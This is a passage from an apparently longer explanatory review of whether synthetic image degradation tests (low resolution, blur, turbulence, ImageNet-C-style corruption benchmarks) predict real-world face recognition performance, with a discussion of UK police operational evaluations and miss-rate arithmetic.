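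More elaborate methods transferred even less well. Distillation trains one network to produce embeddings from poor images that are similar to those another network, trained on good images, produces. At the 28-pixel setting, it raised synthetic accuracy to 82.19%, the highest of any method, but its TinyFace score with padded crops was 47.94, below the 48.51 of plain training on shrunken photographs. A small network that translates each probe before recognition reached 81.22% on synthetic images but only 45.22 on TinyFace, below ordinary training. Across these four methods, the rank correlation between the synthetic and native results is zero.

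The researchers also trained a version on a more realistic simulation, which randomly mixed blur, resizing, noise and compression. It scored 53.74 on TinyFace with DFA, better than ordinary training but below simple shrinking to 56 pixels. This version also had a different input layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism.

All these results concern training. They show that developers who rely on a synthetic test can choose the wrong training method for native images. They do not measure how well a synthetic test predicts the effect of low resolution on one finished model.

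### Matching the average without matching the causes

In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) tested whether adjusting the strength of the degradation could correct for the difference for generated faces. They used 200,000 computer-generated images of 8,000 invented people and CASIA-WebFace, a large collection of real web photographs. In each trial, a model compared a probe with six portraits, one of the same person and five of the people most similar to them, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

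FaceNet chose correctly in 73.1% of trials with real faces and 75.5% with generated ones. ArcFace chose correctly in 82.7% and 95.6%, respectively. The generated faces were a fair substitute for real ones when testing FaceNet but were far too easy for ArcFace. Results for generated and real faces could again differ substantially when the researchers degraded the probes by changing the resolution, blur, compression, noise or brightness curve.

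They then built a lookup table that adjusts each setting for the generated faces so that accuracy matches that for the real ones. For example, if a given blur lowers accuracy less on generated faces, the table lists a stronger blur for them. After the adjustment, the curves for the two collections matched well.

When a model is as accurate on blurred images as on real poor ones, the match is only weak evidence that the blurred images predict real performance. If accuracy falls steadily as blur increases, some amount of blur will usually give the desired accuracy, whatever caused the real errors. Suppose a model fails on 18 of 100 real probes, 12 because of head angle and 6 because of blur. A researcher then blurs 100 generated faces until the model fails on 18 of them, all because of blur. New software that halves the errors from blur would prevent 9 failures on the generated faces but only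 3 on the real probes, so the test would overestimate the benefit by a factor of three.

A fairer check would test the table on something that wasn't used to build it. Researchers could build it with ArcFace and test it with another model, or vary blur and noise separately and then see whether the table predicts the errors when both occur together.

Norman and colleagues also used software to degrade the real photographs. Their comparison therefore shows how generated faces differ from real ones under similar operations, but not how those operations compare with the defects in surveillance camera images.

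### The same photographs through real air

Filming a photograph with a long-range camera produces real degradation while keeping the photograph constant. Air at different temperatures bends light by different amounts, so turbulence makes distant faces shimmer, warp and blur. For *DaliID*, Robbins, Bertocco and Boult (2023) displayed two standard face collections on outdoor television screens and filmed them from 770 metres away. They kept 12 recordings of each picture because turbulence changes from moment to moment. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart could give noticeably different embeddings.

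One AdaFace model was right on 99.80% of the original pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, 89.20% when one picture in each pair was captured through the air, and 86.10% when both were. The people and poses were the same in all three tests, so they cannot explain the drop in accuracy. The evaluation followed the dataset's standard protocol, which re-tunes the threshold, so misses could be more common at a threshold fixed on clean pairs.

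The screen, the long lens and the camera also affected the pictures, and the researchers then used software to reduce noise. Filming the same screens from a few metres away would help separate the effect of the air from these other effects. A screen also shows a flat picture with its original lighting, while a real person at that distance moves and turns.

Adding simulated turbulence to both collections would make this set-up an almost direct test of a simulator. Robbins and colleagues wrote that nobody had validated simulated turbulence for face recognition, because the real data were missing. They did find that training on it helped. On a government collection with real probes from up to 500 metres, AdaFace ranked the right person first in 49.96% of searches, and a model also trained on simulated turbulence did so in 56.52%. The simulation evidently has something useful in common with real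 turbulence. But on one of the refilmed collections, training on ordinary blur and shrinking was only about one percentage point worse, 77.13% against 78.16%, so the benefit does not prove that the simulated physics is accurate.

Developers of simulators usually check them against optical theory. *Accelerating Atmospheric Turbulence Simulation via Learned Phase-to-Space Transform* (2021) reports that its simulator matched theoretical predictions of how far parts of the image shift and how much a point of light spreads. This is good evidence about the optics, but two simulators could pass these checks and still produce different recognition errors.

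Comparisons with real footage are less encouraging. *Unsupervised Methods for Video Quality Improvement* (2025) describes simulations that work for weak turbulence but overestimate blur in stronger turbulence. Creating turbulence with heaters in a laboratory does not solve the problem, because light travels too short a distance through the hot air. According to *Deep Learning Techniques for Atmospheric Turbulence Removal* (2024), none of the simulators it describes matches the appearance of real sequences.

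*A comparison of different atmospheric turbulence simulation methods for image restoration* (2022) comes closest to a test on faces. The researchers used five simulators to train two restoration networks, restored real images from LRFID and measured recognition with ArcFace. One simulator gave the best results in most cases. The comparison ranks simulators by how well they train restoration software, and again leaves open whether a model makes the same errors on simulated and real turbulence. In *Weakly Supervised Face and Whole Body Recognition in Turbulent Environments*, Nikhal (2023) says restoration often preserves a realistic look instead of the features that identify a person, and attributes this to a lack of large collections with turbulent and clean versions of the same image.

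Native surveillance and long-range images remain very hard to recognize. In Robbins and colleagues' tests on IJB-S, the same AdaFace model ranked the right person first in 69.52% of searches when the gallery held good pictures, but in only 27.90% when both probe and gallery came from surveillance video. Even these figures leave out many faces, because the detector found only 7.28 million of the 15 million that annotators had marked. *GaitFace* (2026), which introduces a new long-range collection, found standard models practically ineffective at the distances it tested. A network with 18 million parameters also beat one with over 140 million that the researchers had included for maximum accuracy, so a model's reputation on ordinary photographs does not reliably predict how well it works at long range.

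### A simulation that transferred

Simulated surveillance pictures have worked for one narrower task, fitting the formula that forensic laboratories often use to convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the score is if the two images show the same person than if they show different people. Fitting the formula requires examples from similar images. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, used generated faces that he had reduced to about 64 or 32 pixels across and degraded with blur, noise and JPEG compression. He then applied the fitted formula to the real surveillance images in SCface.

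The measure of success, Cllr, is 0 for perfect likelihood ratios and 1 for uninformative ones. The formula from generated faces scored 0.020 and one fitted to SCface scored 0.018, and their confidence intervals overlapped widely. With either formula, the likelihood ratio supported the wrong conclusion in 0.5% of comparisons.

The result depended on first adjusting each score by comparing the image with 600 other generated faces. Cllr rose to 0.13 without that step, and when a variant of the step was used, the formula wrongly favoured a match in 4% to 7% of non-mated comparisons. Geradts chose the successful combination after trying several, and SCface has only 130 people, so he calls for confirmation on other real surveillance collections.

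His results on demographic groups agreed less completely. Generated and real faces mostly showed bias in the same direction, with likelihood ratios too high for South Asian faces and too low for European ones. The size of the bias varied, and using a second image generator roughly halved the differences. Most of the real faces in this check were ordinary photographs, some of which he had degraded with the same software, so the check tested the generated faces more than the simulated camera.

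To test a simulated camera directly, researchers would photograph the same people from near and far in one session. They would measure the detail, noise and compression in the distant pictures, degrade the near ones to match, and compare both sets with the same gallery at a fixed threshold. They should also check whether the system misses the same people in both sets. If it misses 120 of 1,000 people in each, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 14. An overlap of 100 would be much stronger evidence that the simulation makes recognition fail for the same reasons. Repeating the near and distant photographs would show how much the misses vary anyway, and testing a second camera would show whether the simulation works for cameras other than the one used to build it.

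## How do these tests relate to general corruption benchmarks?

Researchers in object recognition also degrade good photographs, and they have debated for years whether the results hold in real conditions. Most use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "Persian cat" and "toy poodle", to test classifiers, programs that name the category. Since 2019 they have usually used corruption benchmarks, which are standard test sets made by applying many degradations at several severity levels to an existing dataset. OODFace applied the same method to faces.

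### From curves to a single score

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They varied blur, noise, contrast and two kinds of compression one at a time, in about ten steps each, to find the level at which accuracy begins to fall. Even moderate blur greatly reduced accuracy, while JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting dropped below 10. With noise of σ = 90, the networks classified fewer than 20% of the objects correctly, although people could still recognise them easily. Karam had helped to make a degraded version of Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2015, but that work included no tests of recognition models.

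Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this kind of experiment into a fixed test called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects, and four digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 degraded versions of every photograph. They published the finished images to stop researchers from changing the test or picking favourable results. They also discouraged training on the test corruptions and supplied four others for development.

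Their score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If *E*(*s*, *c*) is the share of images that the model names wrongly under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = Σ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*), with *s* from 1 to 5

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, so AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Suppose there are only two corruptions, and a model's average error is 40% under noise and 30% under changed brightness, while AlexNet's is 80% and 40%. The model's corruption errors are 40/80 = 50% and 30/40 = 75%, so its mCE is 62.5%.

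Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes easy and hard corruptions more comparable, but it also weights them differently. In the example, one extra percentage point of error adds 1.25 points to the corruption error for noise and 2.5 points for brightness. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) therefore reports the plain average error beside the mCE. It also notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so small differences between published scores may not reflect differences in robustness.

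A model can do well on corrupted images simply because it does well on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts the error on clean images:

relative CE(*c*) = Σ [*E*(*s*, *c*) − *E*(clean)] / Σ [*E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*) − *E*_AlexNet(clean)]

ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images because its error rate on clean images is 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Corruption adds slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet.

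### Why 50% can mean total failure

OODFace uses a different score. Kang and colleagues define the relative corruption error (RCE) from accuracy *A*, averaged over corruptions and severity levels:

RCE = (*A*(clean) − *A*(corrupted)) / *A*(clean)

This formula would suit ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 equally common categories is right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that fell from 80% accuracy to guessing under heavy corruption would have an RCE of 99.9%. But half of the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild are mated, so a guess is right 50% of the time. A face model that fell from 99.8% to guessing would have an RCE of (99.8 − 50)/99.8, or 49.9%. An RCE of about 50%, which looks like a loss of half the model's ability, therefore means that the model is only guessing.

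Dividing by *A*(clean) − 50% instead of *A*(clean) would fix the scale. Under the strongest defocus in OODFace, AdaFace's accuracy fell from 99.83% to 74.87%. That is an RCE of 25%, or a loss of 50% on the corrected scale.

The RCE also stays small when errors multiply at accuracies near 100%. If accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.0%, the RCE is only 0.8%, yet the model makes five times as many errors. ImageNet-C's score is a ratio of errors and would rise with the error rate, so values from the two benchmarks cannot be compared.

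### From naming objects to comparing faces

An ImageNet classifier picks the category with the highest score, however low that score is. If blur lowers the score for "cat" from 0.70 to 0.40 and raises the score for "dog" from 0.20 to 0.35, the answer is still "cat". A face recognition system with a threshold accepts a match only if the score is high enough. If the threshold is 0.40 and the same blur lowers the score for two images of one person from 0.70 to 0.39, the system misses the match, even if every stranger scores far lower. The face task closest to ImageNet-C is a ranked search without a threshold, in which the right person only has to come first.

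ImageNet-C tests a classifier on the same categories it was trained on. A face recognition model normally has to compare people who were not in its training data, so it needs to preserve the small differences between any two faces. A classifier can also use the background, such as water around a boat, but an aligned face crop contains little background.

The tolerable error rates also differ. A classifier that named 95% of ImageNet-C images correctly would be excellent, but a face system may have to keep false matches to one in a million, which is too low a rate to measure with 6,000 pairs. Object classifiers also don't need a separate step to find the eyes and straighten the image, so ImageNet-C has no equivalent of the alignment failures and rejections that can dominate results for complete face systems.

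Degrading both images in a face comparison, instead of only one, could affect false matches. Kang and colleagues describe corrupting the whole aligned dataset, which probably means that both images in each pair were degraded. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, in which corruption drew the embeddings of different categories closer together. If face embeddings behave the same way, photographs of two different people will get higher similarity scores when both are degraded. The exposure results from MORPH fit that prediction but do not test it directly.

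### One factor or one average

A covariate study estimates how one factor changes errors, while a corruption benchmark ranks models by an average over many factors. Dodge and Karam's curves show roughly how much blur a network tolerates, but a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% doesn't, because a model that handles blur well and noise badly could have the same mCE as a model with the opposite pattern.

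The average also depends on how the corruptions are weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, and they wanted their set to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. However, the mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, so JPEG compression counts as much as frosted glass. Noise makes up a fifth of the average because three of the corruptions are types of noise.

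The weights given to different corruptions can decide which model ranks first. In the OODFace summary table, AdaFace has the highest average accuracy of the 19 open models, at 95.20%, and ArcFace is next at 95.16%, a gap of about two pairs in 6,000. ArcFace is more accurate on the five kinds of noise (93.1% against 89.2%), while AdaFace is more accurate on the other 15 corruptions (97.2% against 95.8%). The next table shows the averages recalculated with different shares for noise.

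| Share of noise in the average | AdaFace | ArcFace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, as in ImageNet-C | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| 25%, as in OODFace | 95.20% | 95.16% |
| 50% | 93.2% | 94.5% |

The ranking reverses when noise makes up more than about 26% of the average. Adding a sixth kind of noise with typical results would be enough to reverse it. Kang and colleagues attribute AdaFace's lead to its training method, but a lead this small depends on how many kinds of noise they included. The example shows how the weights affect the ranking, but it does not settle which model is better, because the detailed OODFace figures for AdaFace are higher than those in the summary table.

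Severity levels are another source of arbitrary weights. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found that "Gaussian blur" at the same numbered level differs between two widely used sets of degradations. They suggest measuring the average difference between clean and degraded images at every level, in pixel values, in structure and in the features of a neural network. By these measures, the ImageNet-C levels are unevenly spaced. Becker and colleagues point out that the measures describe how much an image has changed and do not predict how hard it is to recognise.

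### The dispute over natural images

In 2020 two groups drew opposite conclusions about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 models under 213 test conditions. They first removed the advantage that a model gets from being accurate in general. From ordinary models, they estimated the accuracy β(*x*) on a new test set that usually goes with an accuracy of *x* on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds that estimate:

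effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the standard set)

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard set usually score 68% on the new one, and those that score 90% usually score 79%. A model that scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the new one then has an effective robustness of +7 points, while one that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −3 points, even though its score on the new set is higher.

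Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on synthetic corruptions and on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as the original ImageNet test set. The correlation was only 0.24. Most methods that helped with synthetic corruptions gave little or no benefit on natural test sets. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Results on some individual corruptions, including Gaussian blur, predicted results on natural test sets better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions did not make models substantially more robust.

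This is strong evidence against treating average corruption accuracy as a general measure of robustness. It is much weaker evidence about robustness to poor image quality, because ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs. Robustness to added blur may still predict results on pictures that were blurred when taken, even if it doesn't predict results on a new set of mostly sharp pictures.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested that case by comparing ten models on 1,000 naturally blurry pictures collected from Flickr and on the four synthetic blurs of ImageNet-C. The table shows five of the models, all based on ResNet-50. AugMix training blends several simple alterations of each picture, and DeepAugment passes pictures through deliberately disturbed networks.

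| Training | Error, clean images | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| With speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| With AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

The ten models rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. The correlation is about 0.95 without ResNet-152, whose four printed synthetic blur errors do not match their printed mean. The model with both DeepAugment and AugMix had the best result, which general accuracy cannot explain because that model was slightly worse than the ordinary one on clean images.

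The size of the improvement carried over less well to real blur. Training with both methods reduced error by 20 percentage points under synthetic blur but only 7 under real blur. An engineer could have used the synthetic test to choose a training method, but would have expected almost three times the benefit found under real blur.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a controlled stand-in for real-world robustness. Their results support this for blur, the only ImageNet-C corruption they matched with natural examples. In another of their tests, models trained on North American shopfronts had about twice the error rate on French ones, and none of the training methods helped much. ImageNet-C was unlikely to predict that failure because it tests image-quality defects such as blur and noise, not differences in building style.

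Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. Data augmentation alters training images so that a model learns to cope with the alterations. Researchers usually excluded the test corruptions from their augmentations, but different operations can produce similar images. For example, several shifted copies of a photograph laid over one another look much like motion blur, and models trained on such images did better on motion blur.

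To see how much of the progress depended on such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They matched the difficulty of the two sets for a model with ordinary training.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
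| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, was 8.8 percentage points better than ordinary training on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 points better on the new corruptions, where it also fell behind AutoAugment, which uses a broader mixture of alterations. All seven augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues tested on ImageNet did worse on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the augmentation methods probably did not do worse only because the new corruptions were harder.

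Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to synthetic defects carries over to natural ones only when the two look alike. Hendrycks and colleagues compared synthetic blur with natural blur, while Taori and colleagues compared a mixture of synthetic corruptions with new photographs that had no particular defect. The explanation is plausible, but Mintun and colleagues did not test it on natural images.

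### Are the old corruptions still a useful test?

ImageNet-C was designed to test how models cope with image defects absent from their training data. This is harder now because current models train on huge collections of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION, and easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. When they limited the task to 16 broad categories, scores on ImageNet-C levelled off near the maximum.

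Their replacement uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from other images. The best model tested was right 67.5% of the time, against 55.2% for the best of 19 human volunteers and 19.9% for a version of ResNet-50. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that later models have overtaken, scored 54.1%. The distorted images still contained usable information, since training on similar images raised one large network's accuracy on one of the distortions from 51.2% to 93.6%.

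Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C were similar but not identical. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models, was 0.66, so roughly one pair in six changes places. Some high scores on LAION-C may come from clues that a face crop would not contain. At the highest level, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think models use the remaining background.

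Whether a model has already seen blur matters a great deal when testing how it handles unexpected images, but much less in a covariate study. An operator with a badly focused camera wants to know how many people the system will miss, and a model that copes because it trained on blurred faces is just as useful as one that copes for some other reason. Prior exposure becomes a problem when a developer trains on software blur and then uses results on the same software blur as evidence of how the model will perform with real lenses.

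The old corruptions still expose weaknesses, though fewer of them. *SwordBench* (2026) applied 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to CLIP and related networks, using two object concepts. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise, the grain caused by the random arrival of light, lowered accuracy consistently across networks. The benchmark leaves out the highest severity because corruption at that level often hides the object completely. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports a comparison of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions, in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image network.

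The severity scale is less reliable for models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) questions the assumption that a higher level always makes the task harder, and describes current models as better at recognising what is in a picture than at handling its spatial layout. A benchmark that publishes only an average over the five levels would hide cases where a higher level is easier.

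### What carries over to faces

Corruption benchmarks are as cheap and repeatable as other digital degradation tests, and their results for single corruptions can expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. SqueezeNet, a very small network, is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean ImageNet photographs and has a similar mCE of 104.4%, but its corruption error for JPEG is 134%, which would matter to anyone planning to run it on heavily compressed pictures. OODFace similarly showed how often noise stopped commercial face services from finding a face.

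Face researchers have tested some of the lessons from object recognition, but others remain borrowed.

| Lesson from object recognition | Evidence on faces |
| --- | --- |
| Noise and strong blur do more harm than moderate compression | Tested repeatedly, with similar results |
| Models that are more accurate on clean images tend to do better on corrupted ones | Supported by the OODFace figures |
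| Training can raise scores on synthetic defects more than on natural ones | Tested for low resolution, where the best method on synthetic images was not the best on TinyFace |
| Synthetic and natural blur rank models in the same order | Borrowed; the nearest face evidence concerns small faces and turbulent air |
| A new set of corruptions can reverse the ranking of training methods | Borrowed |
| Training data already contain the test corruptions | Suggested by Kang and colleagues for some corruptions, without a direct test |

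Across the 19 models in the OODFace table, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and average corrupted accuracy is about 0.7. This does not support Kang and colleagues' statement that robustness to common corruptions is uncorrelated with performance on clean images. There are large exceptions, such as TopoFR, which ranks third on clean images and ninth on corrupted ones. Taori and colleagues' correction for general accuracy would therefore be worth applying to faces, but Labeled Faces in the Wild is poorly suited to it. All 19 clean scores lie between 98.2% and 99.83%, which leaves little room to estimate the corrupted accuracy to expect from a given clean accuracy. A harder set of clean pairs would work better.

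It is riskier to assume that a network design that is robust on ImageNet will also be robust on faces. Dodge and Karam found that GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than an AlexNet-type network as noise increased on ImageNet images. When Grm and colleagues trained both designs on faces, GoogLeNet lost more. The reason is unclear because the two studies differed in task, training data and image size. Still, a developer who had chosen GoogLeNet for noisy face images because of the ImageNet result would have picked the less robust design.

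## What can these experiments say about a system in use?

A degradation experiment can show that blur makes a face recognition model miss more people. It can help the operator of a station camera estimate how many people the whole system will miss next month, but only in combination with other tests. It provides very little evidence about whether one particular match is right, which is what someone under arrest wants to know.

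### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| This model is sensitive to this operation | Clean and degraded versions of the same images, at stated strengths and a stated threshold |
| Model A is more sensitive than model B | Both models on the same images, at the same false match rate, with enough people to tell them apart |
| This system will miss 3% of people | The complete system at its own settings, on images like those it will receive |
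| This match is unreliable | The score, the gallery and the other evidence in the case |

Most of the experiments described so far support claims about how sensitive a model is to image degradation, and several support comparisons between models at the degradation strengths tested. Neither kind of result is a forecast of the errors a system will make in use.

Even a correct forecast of a system's error rates does not establish how reliable one match is, because that also depends on how often the person searched for is in the gallery. Suppose a system finds the right person in 40% of searches with poor images when that person is in the gallery, and returns a stranger in 1% of searches when the person is not. If half of the people in 1,000 searches are enrolled, and we ignore searches that return a stranger for an enrolled person, the system returns about 200 right people and 5 strangers, so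 98% of its matches are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are enrolled, it returns 8 right people and about 10 strangers, so fewer than half of its matches are correct. A likelihood ratio like those Geradts calculated measures how strongly one score supports a match, but an investigator still has to combine it with how plausible the match was beforehand.

### Technology, scenario and operational evaluations

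The biometric testing standard, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes three types of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs stored images through algorithms, so each one can receive the same input. In a scenario evaluation, recruited people use a complete system in a mock-up of its intended setting. An operational evaluation measures a system in its real setting, with the people who normally pass through it.

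Degradation studies are technology evaluations on altered images, so they leave out the camera and the behaviour of the people in front of it. Operational evaluations include both, but the evaluator often doesn't know who the passers-by are, so can't tell whom the system missed.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is a technology evaluation of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the software that searches the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory used the same good photographs as in its Idemia test. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Adding a threshold produced a clear trade-off:

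| Threshold | Enrolled people missed | Searches for unenrolled people that returned a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Idemia's algorithm made no errors of either kind on these photographs across a range of thresholds. That supports a comparison between the two products on good images, but it does not show which is more accurate on blurred ones. The photographers kept the blurred phone pictures they had to retake. Those "outtakes" would make a useful further test, because each has a good counterpart of the same person from the same session.

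### The same people in photographs and on the street

The laboratory's earlier test of live face recognition came much closer to real use. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, and wanted to know how it performed in operation. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the test, which used NEC's NeoFace V4. In July and August 2022, volunteers walked past police cameras about 4,000 times during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The police watchlists did not include the volunteers, so the laboratory later replayed the video against lists that did.

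This design combines operational and scenario evaluation. The crowds, cameras and weather were those of a real operation, but the recruited volunteers and the replay are closer to a scenario evaluation.

When given still photographs of the volunteers, the software always ranked the right person first among about 178,000 images. On live video, it recognised them on 89% of their walks at the default threshold of 0.60. Nearly all of this difference came from capturing and processing faces in moving video, not from the threshold. The right person scored below 0.653 in only 13 of roughly 4,000 still-image searches, so a threshold of 0.60 would have missed that person in at most about 0.3% of searches.

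Crowding was one reason. The software recognised volunteers on 91% of walks when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and on 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, it recognised volunteers shorter than 170 cm on 77% of their walks and taller volunteers on 91%, probably because other people hid the shorter volunteers from the camera. An experiment that blurred or compressed portraits would not have revealed this problem.

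The realistic setting also reintroduced confounding. Volunteers aged 20 or under had a lower recognition rate than older ones, but most of the younger group were police cadets who came on the busiest day, and they tended to be shorter. Mansfield attributes their lower rate to a combination of age, height and crowding. A laboratory experiment after the field test could help separate these causes by covering parts of the same faces in controlled amounts.

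In Cardiff, extreme heat made the cameras malfunction, and the replacement recorded smaller faces at less frontal angles. Recognition dropped significantly. The laboratory then set the detector to accept smaller and more turned faces, and accuracy returned to its earlier level. The detector's original settings had excluded faces that the matcher could recognise. A degradation test on aligned crops would not have revealed this cause, because such crops bypass the detector.

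Looser detection settings also helped in London, at a small cost in false alerts:

| Threshold | Detection settings in London | Walks recognised | Walks with a false alert, 178,000 images enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | Stricter | 79% | 0% |
| 0.60 | Stricter | 85% | 0.25% |
| 0.60 | Looser | 89% | 0.30% |
| 0.56 | Stricter | 94% | 1.15% |

Mansfield observed that some of the extra faces were of poorer quality and more likely to produce false matches. The evidence is weak, since the number of walks with a false alert rose only from ten to twelve.

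The 89% figure has limits too. The organisers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. The enrolled portraits were recent and well lit, while a police watchlist may contain old or poor ones. The laboratory counted false alerts only for volunteers, because nobody had reliable identities for the rest of the crowd.

### Software, settings and people

A laboratory result applies to the version of the software tested. An earlier version of NeoFace had recognised about 72% of people on watchlists in four deployments, with a false alert rate of about 0.1%. The new version may not account for the whole improvement to 89%, because the deployments also differed. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia evaluation explains that the UK government commissioned a separate test of the algorithm intended for a planned national matching service. A degradation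 curve for an open ArcFace model is even less informative about either police product.

Gallery size has to match as well. Mansfield estimated the false alert rate for a watchlist of 10,000 by dividing the measured 0.30% by 17.8, which gives about 1 in 6,000. The rate can be scaled up for larger galleries in the same way. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. That is about 105 times the size of the gallery in the Cognitec test. At a threshold of 0.85, the measured false positive rate of 0.2% would grow to roughly 20% if every extra photograph added the same risk. This estimate is rough because the test gallery had equal numbers of men and women and of three ethnic groups, and the database probably does not.

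Capture guidance and retakes can prevent errors that an experiment counts. In the London and Cardiff test, the right person scored lower than at least one stranger in five phone photographs. Reflections in glasses obscured the eyes in four, and the sun cast dark shadows over the eyes in the fifth. An officer who noticed the problem could take another picture, but a second picture with the same glasses in the same light will often fail for the same reason. If each attempt failed 10% of the time, two attempts would then both fail more often than the 1% expected from independent failures, so an evaluator has to measure the benefit of retakes directly.

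Operators can also change the input. The Cognitec software lets a user mark the eyes by hand, and the National Physical Laboratory did this for 28 images whose first results looked anomalous. Manual marking may make an image usable that an automatic experiment would count as rejected. Other changes are much more dangerous. Cuellar and colleagues mention an officer who added features from sharp pictures of faces to a suspect's poor photograph before running the search. The resulting score partly reflects someone else's face, and no blur or resolution curve applies to it.

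The last step in a search is human review. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec evaluation notes that all users of the Police National Database receive training, but neither police test described here measured how well reviewers judge candidates. Their task can be hard because the software picks out the people in a large gallery who look most like the person sought, and the reviewer may have only a blurred picture to tell them apart. An evaluator could measure how well reviewers do by giving them candidate lists with known answers, including some lists without the right person.

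### The mix of images

Suppose a system misses 0.2% of people in good images, 5% in fair ones and 60% in poor ones. Its overall miss rate depends on how often each kind occurs:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of images in a group × miss rate in that group)

At an entrance where 95% of images are good, 4% fair and 1% poor, the result is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 5% + 0.01 × 60% = 0.99%

For surveillance pictures with a mix of 40%, 40% and 20%, it is

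0.40 × 0.2% + 0.40 × 5% + 0.20 × 60% = 14.08%

The software and the threshold are the same, but the second operator sees 14 times as many misses. At the first entrance, poor images make up only 1% of the total but cause about 60% of the misses, so the forecast depends heavily on a small share that is hard to estimate. If the operator inspects 200 randomly chosen images and finds two poor ones, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. Poor images could then add between 0.2 and 2.1 percentage points to the miss rate.

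The operator should sample images from different times of day, seasons and weather, including images in which the detector found no face. A sample drawn only from successful matches will contain too few poor images. "Poor" also needs to mean the same thing in the experiment and at the entrance, because a group with many nearly unrecognisable faces will have a higher miss rate than one with few.

The same weighting applies to groups of people. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, 34% of searches for unenrolled people would return someone if the six combinations of ethnicity and gender were equally common among the probes. With the same software, the share would be 15% for the mix in the census for England and Wales and 13% for the mix in arrest records.

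### Can a quality score place a real image on the curve?

Cuellar and colleagues suggest measuring features such as blur and brightness in real police images and reading the expected accuracy from their experimental curves. They describe the result as a heuristic argument about accuracy. This method would be convenient because the police could measure an image without knowing who is in it.

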